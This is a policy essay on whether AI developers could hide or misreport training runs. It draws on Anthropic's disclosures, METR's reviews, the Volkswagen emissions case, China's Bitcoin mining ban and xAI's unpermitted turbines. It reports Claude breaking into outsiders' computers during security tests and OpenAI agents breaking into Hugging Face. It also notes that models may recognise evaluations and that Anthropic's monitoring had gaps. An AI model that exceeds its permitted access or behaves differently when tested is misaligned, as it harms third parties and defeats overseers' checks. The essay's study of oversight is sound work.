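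Omissions are the hardest kind of misreporting to judge, because nobody can report everything and some details are dangerous to publish. That August, Anthropic also disclosed that contractors had exchanged 133 million messages with its models over eleven months while its bioweapon filters were off (The Next Web, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). If the company had said nothing, a regulator would have needed an insider or the company's logs to find out.

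A company can also disclose an event but misjudge its meaning. Anthropic told the US Congress in a letter that a misconfiguration, rather than misaligned goals, best explained several incidents in which Claude had broken into outsiders' computers during security tests. Congress knew about the incidents, but the company's explanation affected how serious they looked. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the company later walked the letter back and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed it could have handled the matter better.

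### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Some outsiders see more than the public does. In early 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, studied the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, with the companies' permission, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). In October it published a review of one claim in Anthropic's August report, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) was low.

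In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought the claim was probably right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would reveal a higher risk if there was one.

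The reviewers had read the internal version of the report. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think that its monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested, though their overall judgement of the risk stayed the same. Anthropic left out some weaknesses in its monitoring to keep them out of search engines and the training data of future models. Even so, a member of the public who read everything Anthropic had published would have formed too favourable a view of the monitoring.

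Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither. METR made minor changes after the company commented on a draft, but did not change its conclusions. Jurkovic and colleagues state an important limitation at the top of the review, which is that they worked only from the company's internal report. They could find weak arguments and missing evidence in that report, but had no independent way to catch a false figure.

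Two more assessments in November drew on much more of the company's data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic had written that threshold itself and updated it since its previous report. A regulator who relied on the company's word might therefore not have known that there was a dispute over whether the models had crossed it.

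This time Anthropic used its right to redact METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that the information could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and to disclose that redactions had affected the evidence. Readers know what METR concluded and roughly what is missing, but they can't check the reasoning.

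Preparing for an outside review can reveal incidents that a company's own search missed. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts of security tests and found three incidents in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other people's systems. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, staff found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident from January. They then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The first account was incomplete by mistake, but it would have looked the same to outsiders if the company had left out the fourth incident on purpose.

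Amodei has compared evaluators who work inside AI companies to the supervisors whom some regulators place in banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because bank supervisors have legal authority, while METR has only the access that Anthropic grants and can withdraw. Gyges adds that METR has too few staff and that some of them have close social ties to people at AI companies, as METR acknowledges. METR has nonetheless published findings that Anthropic can't have welcomed. The objection about authority is harder to answer, because a company with something serious to hide could end the arrangement.

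### Volkswagen's emissions software

The German carmaker Volkswagen deceived American regulators for years about a product that anyone could buy. From the 2009 model year, it sold diesel cars in the United States with software that detected official emissions tests from signs such as steering wheel position, speed and how long the engine had been running. The software ran the pollution controls fully during a test but reduced them on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs. Regulators first identified about 480,000 American cars with the software, and the company later said that about 11 million cars worldwide had it.

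The people who discovered the fraud were not looking for it. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, wanted to show European governments that diesel cars could meet strict American emissions limits. It hired engineers at West Virginia University, who in 2013 fitted portable measuring equipment to two Volkswagens and a BMW and drove them on ordinary roads in California, and drove one of the Volkswagens to Seattle and back.

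Thompson, Carder and colleagues reported in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014) that on the road the Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, and the Passat 5 to 20 times. The BMW mostly stayed within the limit. Both Volkswagens had met the standard on rollers in a laboratory of the California Air Resources Board, the state's air-quality regulator. This contrast between road and laboratory was the most revealing result, because a fault in the cars would probably have shown up in both places.

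Even then, regulators took 16 months to get an admission. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and in December 2014 began a recall that it said would fix them. The Air Resources Board tested repaired cars the following spring and found that they still polluted too much. Regulators then refused to approve the 2016 models. In August 2015 an employee told California officials about the deception, against instructions from superiors, and Volkswagen formally admitted it on 3 September, about seven years after the first of the cars went on sale.

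From the beginning, regulators could test Volkswagen's cars, demand its documents and stop its sales, but these powers didn't help while they relied on a test that the software could recognise. They needed an independent measurement made under normal driving conditions, and the one that was eventually made cost well under $100,000.

Outsiders can do something similar with a released AI model by using it as customers do and comparing the results with the developer's report. They could not do this with Model 2, which was not available to them. AI models can also recognise tests without being programmed to. In its August report, Anthropic lists as a limitation of its assessment the possibility that its models recognise evaluations more often than it believes. A developer could therefore report a misleading result in good faith.

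### What a subpoena can reach

A regulator may still have the advantage in the end, because misreporting leaves documents and witnesses that can be subpoenaed. The Volkswagen case partly supports this. The company pleaded guilty in 2017 to conspiracy, obstruction of justice and importing cars using false statements, and paid a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion. The obstruction charge was based on the deletion of thousands of documents by about 40 employees. One of the engineers, James Liang, had already pleaded guilty and agreed to help the prosecutors.

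AI developers would also struggle to remove the evidence from their records. Engineers need logs and saved copies of a model to recover from a crash and to plan the next run. Cloud companies keep their own invoices, and former employees remember what they worked on. An investigator who could see the logs of the 100-billion-parameter model would find the missing 2×10²⁴ FLOP fairly quickly. Proving that someone left it out on purpose would be harder, but a message about staying under the threshold might be enough.

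In Volkswagen's case, though, this evidence mattered only after the road tests gave officials a reason to ask for it. For about five years, the documents existed and the witnesses were available, but nobody questioned them. A compute figure that is 18% too low would not give California's Attorney General grounds to investigate either.

In the earlier example of the detection formula, a watcher had about a 34% chance (67% × 50%) of both noticing a hidden project within a year and proving the case. A regulator that could prove every case of misreporting it noticed would need to notice 34% of them to do as well. Meter readings and satellite images will not reveal that many small understatements, so the regulator would have to rely on employees, auditors with access to the logs, and independent tests of the model. For a company with a declared data centre, misreporting a run is therefore probably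 easier than hiding it, as long as the lie is small or concerns a model that outsiders cannot use.

A foreign intelligence service is less able than a regulator to check a declared figure because it cannot compel anyone to hand over the training logs. Unless it steals them or recruits someone who has seen them, it has to compare that figure with an outside estimate, which may be half or double the true one.

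## What happened when China banned Bitcoin mining and miners carried on?

China's ban on Bitcoin mining is the closest case to a test of whether people can hide industrial-scale computing from their own government. In 2021 China tried to eliminate mining from its territory. The state controlled the grid and the main internet providers, could enter any building, and could punish officials who failed to cooperate. Five years later, the country still hosts about an eighth of the world's Bitcoin mining.

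Bitcoin miners run specialised computers that guess the answer to a mathematical puzzle trillions of times a second. The first miner to find an answer adds the next batch of transactions to the currency's public ledger and earns new coins. Analysts measure mining in exahashes per second (EH/s), where one exahash is a billion billion guesses.

The crackdown began in May 2021, and most of the industry shut down within weeks. In September the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning agency, published a notice that banned new mining projects and barred power companies from supplying miners. According to Xinhua's *China to tighten clampdown on virtual currency mining* (2021), local governments would be judged partly on whether they kept new projects out.

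### The fall to zero and the return

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, at the University of Cambridge, keeps the best-known record of where miners work. *Geographic shift* (Rauchs, 2021) puts China's share of world mining at 75.53% in September 2019 and 46% in April 2021, just before the crackdown. The centre's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) reports that the share fell to about zero in July and August, then jumped to 22.29% in September.

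These figures depend on what miners reveal about their location. Most miners join pools, which combine their members' computing power and share out the rewards. A pool can see the internet address each member connects from, which indicates a country. Three or four pools sent their totals by country to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, whose researchers extrapolated from them to mining worldwide. The Centre's *Methodology* puts the sample at 32% to 38% of all mining.

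A miner who connects through a server in another country appears in the data as mining in that country. In the August 2021 data, Ireland and Germany together had 9% of world mining, or about 11 EH/s, although Cambridge knew of no meaningful mining in either. Chinese miners had a strong reason to disguise their location that summer, so China's recorded fall to zero and sudden return could both be partly artefacts.

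The fall in China's reported share was mostly real. Analysts can calculate the network's total power from how quickly miners solve the puzzles, wherever the miners claim to be. Rauchs reports that this total dropped by 38% in June 2021, roughly China's previous share. *Explaining Sustained Blockchain Decentralization with Quasi-Experiments* (2025) similarly finds that the drop in total power matches the drop in China's reported share, which makes it unlikely that pools and miners had simply hidden the machines.

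That check can't distinguish a complete shutdown from a nearly complete one. If China had 46% of the network and the network lost 38%, miners with about 8% of the old total would have kept going and made up 13% of what remained. This estimate is rough, because China's share was already falling and miners elsewhere were adding machines. But industry insiders also doubted the official figure of zero, telling CNBC in December 2021 that as much as 20% of the world's mining was still in China.

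The rebound in China's reported mining looks less real than the earlier drop. It rose by about 30 EH/s between August and September, and Cambridge's researchers doubted that anyone could find or build hidden sites that fast. Their figures imply that world mining grew by only about 16 EH/s in that month, so at least 14 EH/s of the Chinese increase must have replaced mining that the data had previously placed elsewhere. The researchers' explanation is that many miners had carried on in China all summer while appearing to be abroad, and later felt safe enough to connect through Chinese servers.

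So the ban was less successful in July than it appeared from the data, and mining recovered more gradually than the September figures implied. Underground mining then seems to have grown. China's share of the network slipped to 21.11% by January 2022, but the whole network was expanding, and Chinese mining rose from 30 EH/s in September to about 40 EH/s in January, according to the same data.

### Mining in China since 2025

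Hashrate Index, a data service owned by the mining company Luxor, publishes more recent estimates. Its *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* for the last quarter of 2025 estimates China's share of world mining at 14.1%, or about 145 EH/s, behind only the United States and Russia. That is nearly as much computing power as the entire world network had in January 2021, although newer machines do far more computation per unit of electricity.

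Hashrate Index combines pool data with sales of mining machines and the spread of the software that runs them, so it relies less than Cambridge did on miners' apparent locations. Other evidence supports its findings. A Reuters report reprinted by GulfBase (2025) cites an estimate of 15% to 20% from the data company CryptoQuant. The report also says that Canaan, a large maker of mining machines, earned 30.3% of its revenue in China in 2024, up from 2.8% in 2022. Selling the machines remained legal, so these sales appeared in public accounts.

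Even so, outsiders struggle to measure changes in Chinese mining, although anyone can calculate the industry's worldwide total. In December 2025 officials moved against miners in Xinjiang, a north-western region with plenty of cheap power. Harper (2025), in *China BTC miners shut down roughly 1.3 GW in Xinjiang*, reported industry estimates that up to 100 EH/s had gone offline. But TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin Network Shrugs off China Crackdown* (2025) found that pools serving North America had the steepest falls on the day of the drop, and put the Chinese effect at about 20 EH/s.

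By the third quarter of 2026, China's share was 12.2%, or about 115 EH/s, according to Philpot's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update*. Modern mining machines use 14 to 17 joules per trillion guesses, so this much mining needs at least 1.6 to 2 gigawatts. That is 16 to 20 times the power of the 100,000-chip AI cluster in the earlier example.

Hiding was only part of the reason mining survived. Hashrate Index's *Top 10 Bitcoin Mining Countries of 2026* calls Chinese mining "underground and semi-tolerated", and some officials went further and protected miners. Bloomberg (2021) reported that one official from Jiangxi province did so before the authorities expelled him. The surviving share therefore includes both mining the state failed to find and mining it chose to leave alone, and no available data separate the two.

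### How officials searched

The authorities looked mainly for unusual electricity use and suspicious network connections. The planning agency told local officials to investigate abnormal power consumption, and the national grid company refined its methods for spotting it. Investigators also knew the internet addresses of the major mining pools and, with help from the state-owned internet providers, could find out which customers connected to those addresses, as The Block's *China's escalated crypto mining crackdown sparks a new round* (2021) describes.

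Network records could reveal very small operations. In October 2021 officials in Jiangsu, a coastal province, announced that they had found about 4,500 network addresses linked to mining, a fifth of them at public institutions. According to Fortune's *Hundreds of banned crypto miners were using electricity at China's state firms* (2021), the miners used 260,000 kilowatt-hours a day, or 0.01% of the province's demand. That averages 2.4 kilowatts per address, about as much as an electric kettle uses, which would be too little to notice in a building's power bill.

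Bloomberg's *China Intensifies Hunt for Cryptocurrency Miners in Hiding* reports that inspectors also went to colleges, research institutes and data centres, because some miners had posed as data researchers or storage companies. In a 2022 notice, the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization ordered data-centre operators to inspect themselves and sign a pledge that they did no mining. Operators who broke the pledge faced higher electricity prices and a mark on their public credit record. Like the American and European AI rules, the pledge depended on companies reporting on themselves, but Shanghai's officials could also use grid and network records.

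Size largely determined who survived. The biggest miners had the money and foreign contacts to move abroad, and many quickly did. Medium-sized operators fared worst, one expert told CNBC, because their electricity use was easy to pick out. Smaller miners spread their machines over many places where the extra load looked ordinary, and some used local power outside the main grid. One of these smaller miners said that by the end of 2021, a site above one megawatt counted as sizable.

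Officials also had less reason to pursue small sites. A government that wants to save electricity loses little by missing a few machines in a workshop. In November 2021, the planning agency announced that it would concentrate on industrial, centralised mining and on state-owned entities (Ouyang, 2021, *More crackdowns aimed at currency mining underway*). The accounts of how small miners escaped come from people who had not been caught, and nobody has published a count of the small sites that officials closed.

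### How far AI training resembles mining

The Chinese case is a poor guide to frontier training in one important respect, because mining machines work almost independently. Each makes its own guesses, so a thousand machines in a hundred buildings earn about as much as a thousand in one. The chips in a frontier training run, however, have to keep exchanging results. Rahman explains that developers put them in one place so that the chips can use very fast connections and share memory, and so that one team can repair everything.

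Developers can also spread training over separate sites. In modelling for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published in May 2026, Rahman found that this is feasible at modest scale but that the cost rises steeply towards the frontier.

Discovery also does more damage to a training run than to a mining business. A miner with 20 sites, each with an independent 5% chance of discovery in a year, can expect to lose one site and keep 95% of the income. If a training run depends on 20 such sites, officials have a 64% chance of finding at least one that year, and the equipment, records or staff there may lead them to the others. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) adds that technicians would have to set up and maintain every site, and the developer could not be sure that none of them would report it.

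AI chips are also harder to obtain than mining machines. After the ban, miners trying to sell their equipment flooded the second-hand market, and Chinese factories could legally keep making more. Advanced AI chips are scarce and expensive, and they come from a few designers whose sales a government can track. Mining equipment is also highly mobile, as *The Unintended Carbon Consequences of Bitcoin Mining Bans* (2024) notes, and some of it travels in ready-made containers. Before the ban, many Chinese miners trucked their machines between provinces every year to follow cheap hydropower. An AI cluster, with its cooling system and dense cabling, is much harder to move.

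Miners can also stop and lose almost nothing but income. Many switched off in mid-2021, waited a few weeks to see whether the government was serious, and started again. A developer can pause a training run and resume from a saved copy, but its expensive chips sit idle and lose value while competitors advance.

In other respects a training run is easier to hide than a mine. A miner has to stay in contact with a pool or with the Bitcoin network to get paid, and that contact exposed many of the miners in Jiangsu. A training run inside one building can go for months without sending its results anywhere. The network search would help find dispersed training, but it would probably miss a run at a single site.

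Inspectors would also find it harder to recognise illegal AI development than illegal mining. A Bitcoin mining machine has no other use, so finding one in a working rack during a ban is close to proof of a violation. Finding AI chips proves much less, because they have many legal uses.

AI also has no public total like the one for computing power on the Bitcoin network. Cambridge's researchers could test China's reported figure of zero because they knew how much computing power the whole network had lost. The nearest equivalent for AI is the number of chips sold, and Epoch AI could match only about a quarter of those chips' capacity to known data centres.

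Jiangsu's results came out about five months after the crackdown began. Miners who had worked through the summer kept the coins they had earned, but officials could still stop them from earning more. A three-month AI training run that started in May, however, would have been over by August, before the results came out.

How relevant China's experience is to AI therefore depends on the size of the training run. The 100,000-chip cluster draws a hundred times the load that Chinese miners came to regard as sizable, and a government that searched as hard as China did would almost certainly find it. A run that only just reaches the European threshold needs less than a megawatt if it is spread over nine months, and Chinese miners kept sites of that size running despite a national ban.

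## Why do regulators fail to act on what they could see?

Chinese officials searched hard for Bitcoin miners and still missed many. Regulators elsewhere have had good evidence and taken months to act on it. Some regulators lack regulatory capacity, meaning the staff, money, skills and legal powers to find and prove violations. Others serve the interests of the companies they regulate, which is called regulatory capture. A regulator may also be capable and honest but unwilling to act, because its officials, or the government above them, value the project more than the rule it may be breaking.

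These causes look much alike from outside because in each case the regulator does nothing. One test is whether the regulator acts when someone else gives it the evidence. If it only lacked the staff to find it, it should then act. Captured and unwilling regulators are harder to tell apart, but an official who corruptly protects a company usually has to deceive superiors, while one who follows government policy can defend the decision in public.

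xAI's gas turbines are a well-documented example from the AI industry. The dispute is about power plants and air pollution, not a hidden training run, and xAI had announced the data centres themselves. It is useful here because the evidence was unusually simple and the authorities had it early.

### Thirty-five turbines in Memphis

Residents noticed turbines at the Colossus site soon after xAI announced the project in June 2024. That August the Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC), a non-profit that represents local campaigners, asked the Shelby County Health Department for any air permits and learned that there were none. SELC's *Inside Memphis’ fight against xAI* says the group then wrote to the department on 26 August and urged it to investigate. Data Center Dynamics reported that SELC believed xAI had 18 turbines on the site at the time.

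xAI applied for a permit for 15 turbines in January 2025. The aerial photographs that showed 35 followed on 9 April. Data Center Dynamics and the Federation of American Scientists both describe 15 turbines as already permitted by then, but xAI had only applied. The mayor of Memphis, Paul Young, said that just 15 of the 35 were running. SELC arranged a second flight with a thermal camera, which detects heat, and on 24 April it found more than 30 in operation.

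The county did not dispute that xAI was running turbines without a permit. Officials said an exemption allowed this for up to 364 days (Sainz, 2025, *Elon Musk is spending billions on an enormous supercomputer facility in Memphis*). xAI said its temporary generators complied "with all applicable laws". Patrick Anderson, a lawyer at SELC, replied that no such exemption existed for turbines and that the 364 days had in any case run out.

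On 17 June SELC gave notice, on behalf of the civil rights organisation NAACP, that it intended to sue. By SELC's account, xAI then removed all the turbines the permit would not cover. The county approved the other 15 on 2 July and still maintained that temporary turbines need no permit. SELC appealed to the local air pollution board. After a seven-hour hearing in December, the board dismissed the appeal as moot, although several members had voiced serious concerns about the department's decisions.

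In Memphis, the county had SELC's letter more than seven months before the photographs. The case looks like a success when measured from the photographs, because the extra turbines were gone within about three months. But just over ten months passed between the letter and the permit, long enough for a developer to complete three training runs of three months each.

The county attributed the delay to its reading of the law, which it may have held sincerely. A shortage of staff doesn't explain the delay, since a non-profit had supplied the evidence and anyone could count the turbines. Local government also stood to gain financially from the project. xAI estimated that tax revenue from the data centre would probably exceed $100 million by the following year, and the city had decided to spend a quarter of its share of the property tax on nearby neighbourhoods. Nothing on the public record shows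 that this money influenced the health department, but it gave the city's leaders a reason to welcome the department's reading of the law.

### Sixty-nine turbines in Mississippi

xAI then moved its turbines question to another state. On 16 July 2025 its affiliate MZX Tech bought a former power plant in Southaven, Mississippi, just across the state line from Colossus 2. That month the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality told xAI that turbines there would need no permit as long as they were mobile, which meant mounted on trailers, and temporary, which meant on site for less than 12 months.

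xAI started with 18 turbines in August. The public had no sign of them until November, when neighbours began to complain about the noise. Rozier (2026), in *State sets dates to retire temporary xAI turbines*, reports that xAI kept adding more without telling the state beforehand. In May 2026, when there were 46, the state regulator said that xAI didn't have to tell it. When asked whether there was any limit on the number, the regulator said it was "evaluating the situation", and by the end of July there were 69.

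The federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had by then issued its January 2026 regulation on emissions from gas turbines. Some press reports call it a ruling, but it was not a judgment about xAI. The agency wrote in it that exempting such turbines could leave them "subject to no emission standards at all", as Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'* reports. Wittenberg (2026), in *EPA pokes Musk over using unpermitted turbines for AI*, read this as support for the environmental groups.

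The same regulation also made temporary turbines harder to watch. EPA's *New Source Performance Standards for Stationary Combustion Turbines* (2026) created a category for turbines that stay in place for up to 24 months, and "substantially reduced" their monitoring, record-keeping and reporting. Operators have to keep proof on site that each turbine meets the emission limit, but they don't have to test it every year.

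Nearly two weeks after the EPA published the rule, Floodlight, a non-profit newsroom, flew a drone with a thermal camera over Southaven and found 15 turbines running without permits. The state department replied that the rule left such decisions to the states and had not changed its own decision. The EPA declined to discuss enforcement and referred questions about permits to local authorities, although it states on its website that it will generally step in when a state fails to act. Each authority could therefore treat the other as responsible, and the turbines kept running.

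In March the state issued a permit for 41 permanent turbines with a total capacity of 1.2 gigawatts. About 20 temporary turbines were already powering the data centre, according to E&E News' *xAI gets air permit for unauthorized gas turbines*. The permit did not cover the temporary turbines, and their number kept rising.

On 30 July the state announced a timetable for retiring all 69 mobile turbines. Removals had to begin on 18 August, and the most recent turbines can run until July 2027. Because the permanent turbines were late, 13 of the mobile ones may stay beyond the 12 months on which their exemption had depended, three of them by up to five months. xAI said it was rapidly removing the mobile units as permanent power became available, and spending millions of dollars on reducing noise.

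### The NAACP's lawsuit

The Clean Air Act, the main American law on air pollution, lets private citizens sue a polluter when the authorities do not. The NAACP filed such a suit on 14 April 2026, alleging that xAI and MZX Tech had installed at least 27 turbines, with a combined capacity of at least 495 megawatts, between August and December 2025. That capacity is nearly five times the load of the 100,000-chip cluster in the earlier example. In May the NAACP asked for an emergency order to stop the alleged pollution while the case continued.

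On 15 June the Justice Department asked to join the air pollution suit against xAI and have it dismissed, arguing that the plant powered a data centre "critical to the economy" and to the armed forces. Stanley Woodward, the department's third-ranking official, said that enforcing federal law was ultimately a job for the executive branch, not private groups, according to Altoona Mirror's *DOJ seeks to dismiss air pollution suit against xAI* (2026). Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk's xAI in Southaven lawsuit* reports that Mississippi's governor, Tate Reeves, and the Defense Department's chief AI officer also asked for a dismissal. The state argued that the suit threatened its ability to regulate its own environment.

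On 19 October, Judge Debra Brown ruled that the government could take part in the case but could not dismiss a citizens' suit on its own, according to The Dispute Index's *Judge rejects DOJ's claimed power to end the NAACP's xAI pollution suit* (2026). On 30 October she also rejected xAI's motion to dismiss. *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026) reports her finding that the Southaven plant is not a mobile source under the federal rules that Mississippi has adopted. She accepted that the state had given xAI fair notice of its view, but held that this view did not bind the court.

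Neither ruling decided whether xAI had broken the law or what it would have to pay. By then, nearly 15 months had passed since the first turbines started in Southaven.

The NAACP wants penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. If the court counted the whole plant as one violation, the maximum for a full year would be about $45 million, or 0.2% of the data centre's reported $20 billion cost. If it counted each of the 27 turbines separately, the maximum would be about $1.2 billion, or 6%. A company that expected the lower figure might reasonably treat it as a cost of opening early.

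In this case, officials failed to act mostly because they were unwilling to. The state environment department, the governor and the Justice Department all knew about the turbines and openly defended them. The governor and the Justice Department cited economic or national interests. The officials were following their own governments' policies, and nobody has shown that they deceived their superiors, though campaigners may call this capture because the officials' position matched the company's.

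Under SB 53, only California's Attorney General can sue for the penalties, so nobody outside government could bring the kind of case that the NAACP brought in Mississippi. If citizens could always go to court, a company could not rely on this kind of tolerance from regulators.

Unwillingness to act also makes better surveillance less useful. If the authorities in the earlier detection example acted in time in only 10% of cases, instead of 50%, the chance that concealment fails would drop from 17% to about 3%. The better surveillance would then raise it only to about 5%.

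### Staff and budgets

Turbines are large, hot and easy to count, so a county can police them with a small staff. Checking a company's claims about an AI model takes specialists and computing power, so a lack of capacity more plausibly explains inaction in that case.

The European Union's AI Office had 145 staff in six teams, according to a Commission official cited in Tech Policy Press's *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Touzet, an advocate of early enforcement, says in the same article that only about 35 of them work on enforcement. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* gives a similar figure, 40, for staff who work on AI safety. These staff have to supervise the largest models from every developer that sells in the EU.

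The EU AI Office has struggled with both funding and recruitment. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* puts its budget at €46.5 million, less than half the £100 million that Britain's AI Security Institute started with. The British institute could also hire with less bureaucracy, and at least two of the office's staff moved there in a single year. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the policy group Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models alone by 2030, more than the whole office employs now.

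The nearest American equivalent, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is smaller still. CAISI is the part of the Commerce Department that evaluates advanced models, and it received $10 million of the $1.85 billion that Congress gave its parent agency, according to *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026). That $10 million would buy about 290 H100 chips at their release price, while Colossus 2 has the equivalent of 1.5 million. CAISI does not need as much computing as the companies, because testing a model takes far less than training one and companies can lend evaluators access. But relying on a developer's computers makes an evaluator less independent. Even the White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told Congress in January 2026 that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources", as FedScoop (2026) reported.

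The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls, has to prevent chips from being diverted from a lawful destination to a forbidden one. Much of this diversion happens in countries where American officials cannot enter a warehouse without the host government's consent. More money would pay for more inspectors, but they would still need that consent.

The AI Office has so few people that it has to choose its targets. Touzet recommends that it concentrate on the handful of companies with the most capable models. That is sensible if the main danger comes from models the office already knows about, and it would probably uncover more misreporting than spreading the staff thinly. But it would leave almost nobody to look for an undeclared training run by any other developer.

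Extra staff would help with only some of the problems in the previous sections. Thirty more engineers could examine the training logs of a declared model and might well find an omitted stage of training. But they could not inspect a company the law does not cover, and they would not have changed the outcome in Mississippi, where the regulator had decided there was no violation to investigate.

### Xiao Yi and the mining company

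Bitcoin mining in China offers a clear case of capture. Xiao Yi, the Communist Party secretary of Fuzhou, a city in Jiangxi province, used his office to support a large mining company with public money and electricity. He did this between 2017 and 2021, mostly before the national ban on mining. Chinese state media reported that the company used about a tenth of the city's power, and that Xiao had officials falsify statistics and reclassify its consumption to hide the mining. In August 2023 a court in Hangzhou sentenced him to life in prison for taking bribes and for abusing his power by helping the company.

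The local grid company could not have missed a load of that size. Xiao's help mattered because higher officials relied on figures the city compiled, and he could alter them before they left Fuzhou. Capture can therefore do more harm than inaction, because a captured regulator can falsify records that an idle one would have left accurate for another authority that might read them later. Electricity data are good evidence of a large computing site only if the people who report them have no stake in the site.

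The protection was also fragile because it depended on one man's position. Once investigators from outside the province targeted Xiao, his subordinates and the altered files provided evidence against him. A company that relies on a corrupt official has to trust that official and everyone who carries out the orders.

### Confidentiality agreements

Local officials can keep a project quiet without being corrupt. Data centre developers often ask them to sign confidentiality agreements before sharing plans, and an official who signs may be unable to tell residents who will use the site or how much power and water it needs. Developers have ordinary commercial reasons for this. Landowners raise their prices when they learn that the buyer is a rich technology company, competitors can infer the company's plans from a site's location and size, and many proposals never go ahead. Companies also prefer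 not to publish details that could help someone attack the building.

Officials who sign such an agreement know about the project, but the agreement hides it from the people who might make them act. In Memphis, local officials negotiated with xAI behind closed doors for months before the public announcement, according to SELC, and residents were the first to report the turbines. In Southaven, Krystal Polk, who owns a house opposite the plant, told Floodlight that she knew nothing about xAI's arrival until fences went up across the street. Residents who learn of a project only when the machines start up have missed the months when their objections would have been easiest to address.

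Confidentiality agreements can also keep information from other parts of government. An economic development office may know the tenant's name while the air regulator sees only an application from an unfamiliar subsidiary. Whether the regulator can find out who the tenant is depends on the wording of the agreement and local public records law.

Some American states passed laws against these agreements in 2026. Earlier disclosure should help residents and journalists link a site to its owner, but it also gives foreign intelligence services the same information for free.

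### How quickly a government can change its mind

A company that benefits from a regulator's inactivity cannot be sure it will last. Authorities keep their legal powers even when they don't use them, and one visible incident may be enough to change their priorities. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. On 16 November California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026).

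Four months is fast for a lawsuit of this kind, but longer than the three-month training run in the earlier examples. California also had nothing to discover, because the break-in had a victim outside the company and the public already knew about it. A hidden training run may produce no incident until someone uses the model, and use may not produce one either.

The threat of a later reversal can still deter a company that expects to stay in business. xAI had its regulator's assurance and the support of the governor and the Justice Department, but it still faces a trial over turbines it began using in 2025. A company that hid a training run with one agency's quiet tolerance would have to worry for years about courts, other agencies and the next administration, and former employees would be free to talk to any of them. The threat matters less to a developer who believes a few months' lead will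 be worth more than any penalty.

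## What can a foreign intelligence service see from outside?

Mississippi's regulator could have sent someone to count xAI's turbines on any working day. A foreign intelligence service has no right to inspect the site and depends on what arms-control specialists call national technical means, methods a state can use without the other side's permission. These methods reveal different parts of a project at different stages, and nearly all are better at finding computers than at showing what they are used for.

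### Satellite images

From above, a data centre looks much like a warehouse. Epoch AI tells the two apart by three features that rarely occur together elsewhere: cooling equipment on the roof or beside the building, a row of backup generators, and a substation. Its searches still usually start with a tip. After a newspaper reported that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, its researchers looked through images of the county for freshly cleared land. They recognised the site because its buildings resembled an Amazon data centre in Indiana.

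The same approach works abroad and can give many months of warning. Builders began clearing land for Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, in October 2023, and Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the first AI building was running by June 2025, 20 months later. Some of its cooling fans had a coloured smear in satellite images, a sign that they were spinning, because the cameras record different colours at slightly different moments. Later images showed water vapour above cooling towers and cars parked outside another building. Only two of the site's three zones have as much cooling as AI chips need, which suggests that only part of the site is for AI.

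Images from the start of construction are harder to interpret. The Federation of American Scientists found an image of Khazna's site in Ajman from May 2024, five months before the company announced the project. It shows two fenced construction yards and some storage units, which could have belonged to almost any project. Once Khazna had named the site, images became useful for checking the company's timetable. Khazna first promised a working data centre by the third quarter of 2025. In the April 2025 update that wrongly reported finished steelwork, it gave December 2026 as the end of the first phase, which the Federation's analyst considers realistic. A foreign agency that believed the original date would have expected the computing power more than a year too early.

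At Colossus, local documents made the images more informative. The Memphis utility had published the capacities of two substations, 8 megawatts and about 150. A third looked about as big as the larger one, so the analyst inferred another 150 megawatts, and the utility's own total of 300 confirmed the estimate. Counting cooling equipment had given only a range of 200 to 500 megawatts. An agency watching a more secretive country would often have only that wider range.

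Satellite surveillance is weakest against small sites. In *How to Catch a GPU*, a study of how to enforce AI agreements, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) judge it reliable for sites above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, but say it might miss smaller ones. At the speeds assumed earlier, a 10-megawatt site would take about 175 days to reach California's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP and nearly two and a half years to repeat a run of Grok 4's size. A developer could therefore pass the threshold at a site on the edge of detection, but could not keep up with the frontier there.

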